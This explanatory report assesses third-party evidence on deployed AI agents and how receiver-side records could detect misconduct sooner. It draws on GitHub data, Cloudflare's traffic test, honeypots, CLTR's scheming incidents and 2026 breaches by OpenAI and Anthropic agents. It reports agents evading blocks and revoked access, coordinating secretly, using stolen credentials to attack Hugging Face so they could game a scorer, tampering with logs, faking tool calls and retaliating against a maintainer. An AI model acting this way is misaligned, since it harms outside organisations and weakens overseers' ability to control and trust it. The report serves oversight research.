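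Double reporting is also expensive. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) identifies it as one of the three main causes of cost in the EU's rules on reporting financial transactions. Firms spend most of that money on reconciliation, which includes finding and investigating mismatches and correcting the reports. ESMA still rejected a full move to one-sided reporting because regulators would lose an independent source for checking whether the data are consistent and complete.

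ESMA's compromise would give up some of the independence of two-sided reporting. If a bakery chain fixes its wheat price through a contract with a bank, the bank already has to report for both sides when the chain's derivatives holdings are below a certain threshold. ESMA proposes that financial firms report for all non-financial firms they trade with. Non-financial firms make up about 55% of the parties subject to reporting but account for less than 10% of trades, so the change would relieve many businesses while affecting relatively little data. For those trades, however, the regulator would receive both sides' reports from the same firm. A similar compromise for agents might require independent records from large platforms and payment companies but not from a small flour supplier.

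The number of fields that have to match also affects how useful two records are. According to S&P Global's *EMIR REFIT Reconcilable Fields & ESMA Data Quality Report* (2023), the 2024 rules raised that number from 53 to 149. If the two parties agreed on any one field 99.5% of the time, and errors in different fields were independent, they would agree on all 53 fields in about 77% of contracts, but on all 149 in only 47%. With five fields, such as the agent, action, outcome, time and amount, they would agree on everything in about 98% of cases. Services comparing agent records could start with those five and add others only when an auditor needs them.

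## Studies of deployed agents from outside the companies that run them

Researchers and companies have studied deployed agents from outside, using code repositories, web traffic, decoy servers, a social network for agents and users' posts on X. These studies are the closest examples of third-party monitoring so far, but most covered a fixed period and several of the observers stood to gain from their findings.

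### Pull requests on GitHub

The largest collection of agent activity comes from GitHub, where contributors propose code changes as pull requests. A project's maintainers can merge a pull request, send it back for changes or close it. In public projects, anyone can read what an agent proposed, how people replied and what happened next. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025, written by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). An earlier version, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), held about half as many pull requests.

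The dataset also includes reviews, comments and a full event history for 33,596 of the pull requests, drawn from 2,807 of the more popular repositories, so researchers can see when a maintainer rejected a change and whether another attempt followed. Because the dataset covers both rejected and accepted work, researchers can calculate acceptance rates as well as counts.

According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev recognises agents by their dedicated accounts, labels that agent platforms add and metadata in the code changes. Its 932,791 pull requests therefore exclude agent work on GitHub that has none of these marks. Li and colleagues do not estimate how much they missed or how often a label is wrong.

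Agents also differ in how they are recognised. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit work through the account of the developer who launched them. In the smaller set, 39.7% of pull requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. A developer's comment on work they had Copilot do counts towards this figure, but their comment on work they had Codex do doesn't, because it comes from the same account as the pull request. Codex could therefore seem to receive less scrutiny than Copilot even if developers treated the two alike.

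The agents also did different amounts and kinds of work. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in the smaller set. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), bug fixes made up about 40% of Copilot's pull requests but only 20% of Codex's. This difference in tasks alone could give them different overall acceptance rates. The fairest comparisons come from repositories that received work from at least two of the agents, but these are only 8.3% of the repositories in the smaller set, or about 230.

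A merge shows that someone with authority over the project accepted the work. That person may be the developer who launched the agent, and only 24.2% of the pull requests received a formal review. The record also omits sessions in which the agent stopped before submitting anything, and it usually omits the instructions the agent was following.

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), which reused the dataset to study 465 pull requests, notes another limit. Projects that routinely merge agents' work have already adapted their processes to it, so results from them may not apply to private or older code. When the study appeared in October 2026, the newest pull requests in the dataset were more than a year old.

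Li, Zhang and Hassan work at Queen's University in Canada and, unlike the main observers of web traffic, have no obvious commercial stake in the result.

### Cloudflare, Perplexity and the limits of traffic data

A web delivery network such as Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, so it can observe the same visitor on thousands of them. But it can learn little about the visitor's task from a page request. A single question to an agent can also produce many requests, so request counts don't measure how many people or agents were active.

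In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, a company whose AI system fetches web pages to answer users' questions, of visiting websites that had forbidden it to do so. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) presents a test on new websites and an estimate of traffic as evidence. The test is much stronger evidence than the estimate.

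For the test, Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. Each domain's robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors what they may access, barred all of them. Cloudflare also blocked the two programs that Perplexity publicly identifies as its own. Perplexity still gave detailed answers about the domains' content when Cloudflare asked. The content was new and unindexed, so the best explanation is that some program had fetched it for Perplexity despite the restrictions.

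Cloudflare then repeated the test with ChatGPT. OpenAI's program read the robots.txt file and stopped. It also stopped when Cloudflare removed the ban from the file and blocked the program directly instead, and Cloudflare saw no further attempts under other names. Outside studies rarely compare two products on the same sites, as this one did. But Cloudflare did not report how many domains it used or how many questions it asked, so the test cannot show how often either product complies with a ban or block.

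Cloudflare estimated that, across tens of thousands of domains, Perplexity's declared program made 20 to 25 million requests a day and an undeclared program made another 3 to 6 million. It linked the undeclared requests to Perplexity using machine learning and network signals, and published no error rate.

Perplexity disputed this attribution in *Agents or Bots?* (2025). The company suggested that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, a service that rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's own, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, which would be at most 1.5% of the undeclared traffic. Its other explanation was that Cloudflare wanted publicity.

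No outside party has confirmed either company's number. Browserbase's customer records could probably show how much of its traffic belonged to Perplexity, but Cloudflare, on the receiving end, could not see those records. Even if Perplexity is right about the millions of requests, its objection does not explain how it answered questions about the test domains.

According to Fast Company Middle East, Perplexity did not deny that its agents bypass robots.txt, but argued that a website willing to show a page to a person should also show it to a program acting for that person. Cloudflare's records can show that a program fetched a page after a refusal, but not whether the refusal should have applied to that program, or whether the AI system made the choice during a task or engineers built it into the product.

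Cloudflare sells bot-management services, and its post accusing Perplexity also tells customers that these services block the undeclared traffic. Perplexity benefits from access to websites. Browserbase also has an interest in how websites treat agents. Its *Billions of agents, one internet* accepts that agents need to identify themselves but argues that they will do so only if websites don't penalise them indiscriminately.

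Undeclared agents are a problem for every traffic count. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported in 2025 that some agents using cloud browsers look like ordinary human visitors to publishers. If so, counts that rely on declared names are too low, perhaps by a great deal. TollBit benefits, however, if publishers believe they are missing agents. Cloudflare expected Perplexity's behaviour to change as soon as Cloudflare's post was published, so the findings describe the summer of 2025 and may not describe Perplexity's products since.

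### Decoy servers

Security researchers sometimes set up a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable computer with no legitimate users, and record who breaks in. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used honeypots to look for AI agents among ordinary hacking programs. They planted instructions meant to influence a language model and timed the attackers' responses. Over about three months in 2024, they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents.

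The ratio of one in a million compares agents with attempts, and one attacker can make thousands of attempts, so it is not the share of attackers that were agents. Eight is also a small count. Even if all eight were agents, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about four to 15 in three months. Measuring the decoy's error rate would take a staged test with known agents and known conventional programs.

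Reworr and Volkov work at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that investigates dangerous AI capabilities. Palisade warns about AI hacking and might be tempted to report a high number, so its count of eight candidates is more credible than a large count would have been. But the count is two years old, and agents have become much better at hacking since then.

Most newer decoys are designed for purposes other than counting. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes AgentSnare, which adds fake files and services during an attack, and AgentTrap, which gives fake responses that build on one another. Both try to keep the attacker away from the real target, and neither identifies the model or the software running it. Another system, BlackSea, gathers stronger evidence by getting its own code to run on the attacker's machine. A neutral monitor would have trouble justifying that, because it means entering someone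 else's computer instead of recording what arrives at its own.

All of these systems observe an unusual group of agents. The stock-keeping agent has no reason to visit a decoy, and some attacking agents avoid machines they suspect of being decoys. A honeypot can therefore give early warning of attacks by agents, but it provides almost no evidence of how often agents doing ordinary work exceed their authority.

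### Incidents that users post online

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, studies agents through their users' complaints. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts about AI that suggested deception or surprise and included a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation. They looked for scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that the system's users or developers do not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

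The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging reports of the same event and excluding experiments left 698 incidents.

In one incident, which closely resembles the flour case, an agent whose owner had withdrawn its access to Discord, a messaging service, took over another agent's account and kept posting. In another, an agent that could not delete files in the usual way found a different method. The screenshots are more like short extracts from an operator's log than receiver-side records, but the user chooses the extract and could edit the image.

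Most of the evidence was only moderately strong. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. One scored 8 and none scored 9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some of the worst damage, such as deleted databases, may have resulted from misunderstood instructions rather than scheming.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude scored 0.77 with their consensus. This suggests that Claude rated posts about as consistently as a person would, but it doesn't give an error rate for the whole collection. The team picked the 52 posts partly to include examples of each behaviour, whereas fewer than one in 200 of the posts Claude scored qualified. If Claude wrongly passed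 only one in 500 unsuitable posts, about 365 of the 895 reports (41%) would be false. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low. There is no evidence that Claude made that many mistakes, but nobody has measured how often it passed unsuitable posts.

The process for merging duplicates was also imperfect. When the team checked one group of posts about Replit, a coding service, it counted a later report of a deleted database and a follow-up about a wiped codebase as separate incidents. Such errors probably have little effect on the total. The team accepts that the process may also have merged some distinct incidents.

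Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Growing discussion of the subject therefore doesn't fully explain the increase. But people may also have used agents more, particularly after the release of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, in November 2025, and this would raise the number of incidents even if agents misbehaved at the same rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they cannot estimate how often agents misbehave, because they do not know how many interactions passed without trouble.

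CLTR has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. The original study found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. If the observatory has kept the same method, July was close to the late-winter level and June was roughly half of it. Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the total for 2026 had passed 1,600 by late August and that most reports came from software developers.

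AISI funded the observatory's development. CLTR wants the UK government to require companies to report serious incidents, and the study recommends more investment in this kind of monitoring. A rising count supports both requests, so there is reason to look closely at how CLTR counts. CLTR does publish its full scoring instructions and much of its method.

News-based collections have a different bias, because journalists tend to cover serious or unusual harm, while a programmer on X may post about a deleted folder. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a monitor that finds AI incidents of all kinds, not only those involving agents, through a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that another collection, the AI Incident Database, contained only a small fraction of the incidents on their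 own list. The overlap formula from the previous section would give a very large estimate of how many incidents both lists missed, but the estimate would be unreliable because the lists were compiled to cover different things.

### Agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site launched in late January 2026, seems to offer a public place where every participant is an agent, which the other sources lack. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the activity of 148,000 accounts over one month in January and February. It found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted their communities' norms, much as people do.

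These findings depend on whether agents wrote the posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having more than two million registered agents and no human users in the interaction. But according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), an account registers with an API key, and linking it to a human operator is optional. A key lets a program post through the account but doesn't prove that the program decided what to post.

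*Form Without Function* (2026) cites an investigation by Wiz, a security company, into an exposed Moltbook database containing millions of API keys. The investigation's title describes Moltbook as a social network that "any human can control". Several studies treat human influence as a problem to measure, including *The Moltbook Illusion*, which *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites. Without a reliable estimate of how much of the content people wrote or dictated, studies of Moltbook provide better evidence about how its accounts behave than about how agents behave.

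The number of registered accounts is also a poor measure of activity. At one point Moltbook's home page showed more than 2.8 million agents and 1.5 million posts, or about one post for every two accounts. The site had an incentive to display a large number of agents. Meta, which develops AI models, bought Moltbook in March 2026, so it now controls the data that outside researchers need.

Studies of Moltbook have reached different conclusions about how closely its communities resemble human ones. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) summarises two that found patterns of activity and popularity similar to those in human communities, where a few posts and users attract most of the attention. Another study found that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes, far greater inequality than in human systems. These findings could both be right if attention on Moltbook follows the human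 pattern but is more concentrated.

A more basic disagreement is about what the activity means. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the agents are socialising at all or only giving an "as-if performance". *Let There Be Claws* (2026) recommends caution because the platform is new and has changed quickly. Like the flour supplier's record, the posts are weak evidence on questions of authority because they seldom show what the owner had told the agent to do.

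### Comparing the evidence

| Source | What it can establish | What is missing | Who is overrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub pull requests | What agents submitted and whether a project accepted it | Abandoned attempts, private projects and usually the instructions | Agents that label their work, in popular open-source projects |
| Web traffic | How many recognised requests reach many sites | The task and the owner's permission | Agents that identify themselves |
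| Decoy servers | That agents are among the attackers | All ordinary work | Attackers that search widely for weak machines |
| Users' posts | That a type of misconduct happens in real use | Sessions without incidents | Software developers who post on X |
| Moltbook | How accounts on the site interact | Who decided what each account posted | Agents whose owners want them to take part |

The sources agree most clearly on the narrow point that AI systems sometimes get past a refusal. This happened in Cloudflare's test, several of CLTR's incidents and OpenAI's workplace tests. The evidence comes from a web company, users and a developer, so a flaw in one method is unlikely to explain all of it. It shows that the behaviour occurs outside staged tests, but none of the outside sources can show what share of refusals leads to it. Researchers might be able to calculate that share for rejected pull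 requests from GitHub's records, if they could separate workarounds from the ordinary practice of revising and resubmitting a change.

AIDev's pull requests and CLTR's incidents can't be combined to give a reliable rate of misconduct. Claude Code accounts for only 1.4% of the pull requests in AIDev's smaller set but appears in several of the incidents CLTR describes, so dividing incidents by pull requests would make it look exceptionally prone to misconduct. But the pull requests end in July 2025, and the incidents begin in October. AIDev may also have missed much of Claude Code's work, since the agent submits it through developers' own accounts.

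None of these studies compares how the same agent behaves in different places where it is deployed. AIDev covers many repositories on one platform, and Cloudflare covers many websites, but only as sources of pages to read. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* notes that agents on Moltbook also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools, but its data cover only what they do on the site.

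The closest thing to a record of an agent's behavior across platforms comes from the one incident that CLTR scored 8. An agent submitted a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post shaming him. GitHub's record of the rejection would have looked routine, and the blog's host would have seen only a new post. The public could connect the two because Shambaugh wrote about the incident. The agent's owner later released its system prompt (its standing instructions), which did not tell it to retaliate.

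## Incidents of 2026 and whose records revealed them

Four cases from 2026 show how long unwanted activity by agents can go unnoticed and whose records reveal it. The delays in the table are measured from the first known act against the outside organisation. Attribution is when someone connected the act to a particular company's agents, and notification is when that company told the organisation.

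| Case | Setting | Date of the act | First detection | Whose record revealed it | Time to attribution | Time to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's internal evaluations | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, shortly before 16 July | Hugging Face's revealed the intrusion, OpenAI's its source | 9 days | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | 18 June | By OpenAI in August, unless the portal flagged it earlier | Unknown | 44 to 74 days | 84 days |
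| Three organisations that Anthropic's models breached | Misconfigured evaluations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | At most 120 days | Unknown; public disclosure on 30 July |
| Google's case | A test | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

At least three of the four cases come from testing, so they are weak evidence about the agents that customers use. In its 26 August technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that it had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran with fewer safeguards than customers get.

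OpenAI later measured how often its models broke into infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's own products. The figure is OpenAI's own, and the company describes such experiments as preliminary, but it is still a good reason not to use the intrusion to predict how customers' agents will behave. The incident is more informative about how quickly each company noticed it.

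### Two investigations of one intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of its tasks may be impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the attackers were at most a few percent of them. The counts are approximate because METR's data had gaps and it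 did most of its analysis with AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

OpenAI had several chances to notice that something was wrong before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What the records showed | Who had them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in an unrelated research workload used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI, and probably Hugging Face | Around that time, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission |
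| 27 June | Something was scanning OpenAI's research network | OpenAI | Staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared software store | OpenAI | OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11 July | Confidential data was leaving a Hugging Face server | Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
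| 19 July | Unusual requests were coming from OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation within six hours |
| 20 July | The same credentials appeared in both companies' evidence | Both | OpenAI connected the two investigations |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the early entries as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The clearest example is the alert of 27 June, 14 days before the breach. Staff who investigated it learned that agents were using the software store as a message board, but OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the board's existence or significance. OpenAI's evidence did not reach people who would have stopped the run.

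OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this judgement in hindsight, about a monitor it built itself. An earlier alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the evaluation, which did not happen in June.

Hugging Face found the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a language model sorts the company's security signals and that a combination of those signals exposed the attack. The disclosure dates the detection only to earlier that week. The intruder had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that its weekend response had been slower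 than it wanted.

By 16 July Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it still did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had exposed OpenAI's data. OpenAI says it did not yet suspect its own agents.

The connection came from a second investigation. On 19 July, just over eight days after the first data had left Hugging Face's server, OpenAI received an alert about its own research systems. Its responders traced the activity to an account that the agents had used to store files at another company. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI warned Hugging Face on 20 July to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

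Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs the same sequence from OpenAI's presentation at a security conference. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told.

Most of the dates on OpenAI's side still depend on its own report. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's investigation process or the earlier incidents in training, which were outside its scope. It also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. It therefore did not check when OpenAI first noticed the activity or why earlier alerts had not stopped it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes the limited period that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood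 Research to examine.

### What Hugging Face could and could not observe

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls Hugging Face's first account "the victim's view" and treats the attacker's identity as the part only OpenAI could supply. The two companies' evidence also differed on other points.

| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | What OpenAI's records added |
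|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder do? | About 17,600 actions, with the credentials taken and the data opened | The agents' side of the attack, including attempts that failed |
| Who was it? | An automated agent system running an unknown model | Two OpenAI models, one of them a prototype |
| How many agents took part? | Many short-lived sandboxes, but no count of agents | About 700 |
| Where did it start? | A sandbox belonging to someone else | An OpenAI evaluation whose agents had been reaching the internet since 8 July |
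| What was it for? | The customer content opened was five datasets, apparently linked to a cybersecurity test | The agents' written reasoning |

Even the first row of the table overstates what Hugging Face could have learned from its own servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of a later, more detailed timeline from Hugging Face. The company reconstructed the 17,600 actions from logs that the intruder had left on the outside sandbox, which it retrieved while stopping the attack, and then matched them with logs from its own platform. The sandbox logs gave Hugging Face something close to an operator log, and a receiver that recorded only what arrived at its own servers would not have had them. Because Hugging Face was lucky to recover these logs, the incident probably exaggerates what an ordinary receiver's records would contain.

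The number of agents was harder to establish. Hugging Face's July account describes a swarm of sandboxes, but the later timeline refers throughout to "the agent". A server's operator may not be able to tell which of several hundred agents took an action, particularly when the agents share stolen credentials and tools. The message board showed how the agents divided the work. For example, METR found that one agent assigned research tasks to others and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

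The agents' purpose is still in dispute. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, which fits the datasets they opened. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that prove a task is solved, so they no longer needed to steal them. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each string. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented that check.

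OpenAI's report nevertheless describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's explanation is more persuasive because it accounts for what the agents did with the strings they already had. A record of which files the agents opened would look much the same under either explanation.

Comparing the companies' records could also help test their accuracy. OpenAI reports that some models tried to tamper with their message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found faked tool calls, all small in scale, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's report, though the two may concern different logs. Hugging Face's server logs could show what the agent had really sent if a faked call reached them, but a call that stayed inside OpenAI's systems would leave no such outside record.

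Third parties could also investigate from the receiver's data, because the agents had passed commands and results through public datasets on Hugging Face. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* uses public data about the platform to identify another group of accounts that appeared to be part of the attack. It also reports signs that agents had written to datasets owned by an official Hugging Face account. The paper's attributions depend on similarities in names and behaviour, and only the companies' private records could confirm them.

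Many of the remaining questions are about OpenAI's side. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside researchers should establish after such an incident which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A receiver could help date the agents' actions, but it could not trace them to a training run.

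### Whether a shared record would have shortened the delay

A monitor with a shared receiver-side record could probably have identified OpenAI's agents a few days sooner, but might not have detected the attack any earlier. The agents began using the outside sandbox and the storage account on 9 July, two days before data left Hugging Face's server. If Hugging Face, the storage company and the sandbox's owner had all contributed their records, the monitor might have connected the activity.

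However, the first two records may not have looked alarming. The agents used valid credentials at the storage company, and the application they exploited in the sandbox did not require a login. An entry reading "create, accepted, none found" would describe the storage activity accurately and give a monitor no reason to investigate. Requests also reached Hugging Face through other companies' services, so the sending address did not necessarily show that they came from OpenAI.

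Attribution is a more promising use. The two companies made the connection by finding the same credentials in their evidence, and they could have compared them without exposing any secrets. Hugging Face could have published a hash of each credential it revoked, and any company could then have searched its own systems for a credential with the same hash. Long random credentials, unlike flour orders, are too unpredictable for anyone to recover by hashing every possibility.

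Hugging Face's production credentials had been on the agents' message board since 11 July. If Hugging Face had published hashes of them with its disclosure on 16 July, and OpenAI had automatically searched its research systems for matches, OpenAI could have made the connection four days earlier. Both companies would have had to prepare for this in advance. Publishing hashes would also have been consistent with Hugging Face's wish to keep attack data and stolen credentials inside its own environment.

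OpenAI's evaluations were still running on 19 July, when agents gained control of more of its research infrastructure. Some of these agents used material that agents had left behind during the earlier activity. If OpenAI had connected the cases four days earlier, on 16 July, it might have stopped the runs before the agents gained that control.

The activity of 26 May is the strongest argument for sharing records. That day, 46 days before the July breach, agents used six exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. The agents sent their requests through an OpenAI service for controlled internet access, so the sending address may have been traceable to the company. If Hugging Face had reported that someone at OpenAI was using other people's credentials, OpenAI would have faced outside pressure while its staff were seeing related problems.

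Hugging Face would first have had to realise that the people using the credentials did not own them. OpenAI has also found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion, so a warning about one might not have prevented the other. But in both, agents took exposed credentials and used them to get past restrictions, so an investigation in May might have led OpenAI to look for that behaviour elsewhere.

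### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took 44 to 74 days to find out, and another 10 to 40 days to notify the government.

It is unknown whether the portal's own records flagged the access. The server could have logged the visit without raising an alert, or raised an alert that nobody connected to an AI company. That OpenAI had to notify the government weakly suggests that officials had not traced the access themselves, but the portal may still have recorded it.

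Other records give some idea of how quickly an alert might have been passed on. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) says that Services Australia, which runs Medicare services, reported 89 notifiable data breaches to the privacy regulator in 2024–25, up from 50 the year before. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, citing the same audit, reports that the agency had known about 117 (71%) of the 165 breaches reported since 2018–19 for at least 50 days before it told the regulator.

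Those figures predate the agent's visit and cover breaches of every kind, so they cannot show whether the agency noticed this one. They do suggest that even if it had, a warning might not have come quickly. If the agency had flagged a breach on 18 June and taken 50 days to report it, the regulator would have received the report on 7 August. OpenAI may already have known by then.

A shared record might have helped OpenAI find out sooner, but only if the portal had recorded how it identified the visitor and a monitor had recognised that evidence as pointing to OpenAI. The entry could have left out patients' details, since the time, sender, permission used and result would have been enough for a first inquiry. If the agent arrived through an unfamiliar address with someone else's login, even a complete entry might not have linked it to OpenAI.

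No record would have shortened the second delay, because OpenAI already knew about the access. A deadline for notifying affected organisations would address it more directly. Late notice also makes it harder to check what happened. If the portal kept detailed logs for 90 days, for example, the government would have had only six days after OpenAI's notice to preserve the entry for 18 June.

### Anthropic's and Google's cases

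On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

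The earliest of the three breaches happened 91 to 120 days before the public disclosure on 30 July. Anthropic may have told the organisations privately before then, so it is unknown how long they waited to be told. It is also unclear whether any of them had already noticed an intruder.

A receiver's record could have been unusually useful in the case of the software package. A public package registry handles both the upload and the downloads, so a single record could connect the agent's act to many of the systems it affected, while the owner of one affected system would have seen only one installation. If the registry had identified the package as malicious, it could have helped to find the other systems without waiting for Anthropic. It could have attributed the upload to Anthropic only if something in the account or the request identified the company. For the breaches themselves, too little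 is known about what each organisation recorded to judge whether sharing would have saved time.

Google has confirmed a case from a test in May. It is not known when the activity was detected, when notification took place, or whether an outside organisation recorded the activity. A shared record can shorten a delay only if a receiver held evidence that another party needed, and nothing shows that this was true here.

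### OpenAI's review of past activity

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its August report describes a study covering millions of past runs, which included reviews of reasoning, actions and final outputs. Knowing what had happened in July made it easier to recognise similar behaviour. In these reviews, OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model, although the overall rate had stayed roughly constant.

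OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations about activity by its agents, while the August report on the Hugging Face incident describes only a few outside companies and accounts. The number of notices is not necessarily the number of break-ins, since a company might also send a notice about a failed attempt or a harmless visit.

A review of this kind draws on the agents' instructions and reasoning, so it can find activity that looked ordinary to the receiver and cover many destinations at once. But it comes late, and the outside organisations learn of the activity when the operator chooses to tell them.

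OpenAI or a regulator could use the notices to measure how often receivers detect agents themselves. It could ask each organisation whether its logs contained the activity, whether it raised an alert at the time and whether it knew an AI agent was responsible. If 20 of 100 organisations had raised an alert, the estimated detection rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Organisations that had deleted their logs would need a separate category, because they could no longer check what they had missed.

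Such a survey would cover only activity that OpenAI had found in its own records. To learn what operators miss, an investigator would have to start with suspicious requests in receivers' logs and ask the operators whether they could find the matching runs.
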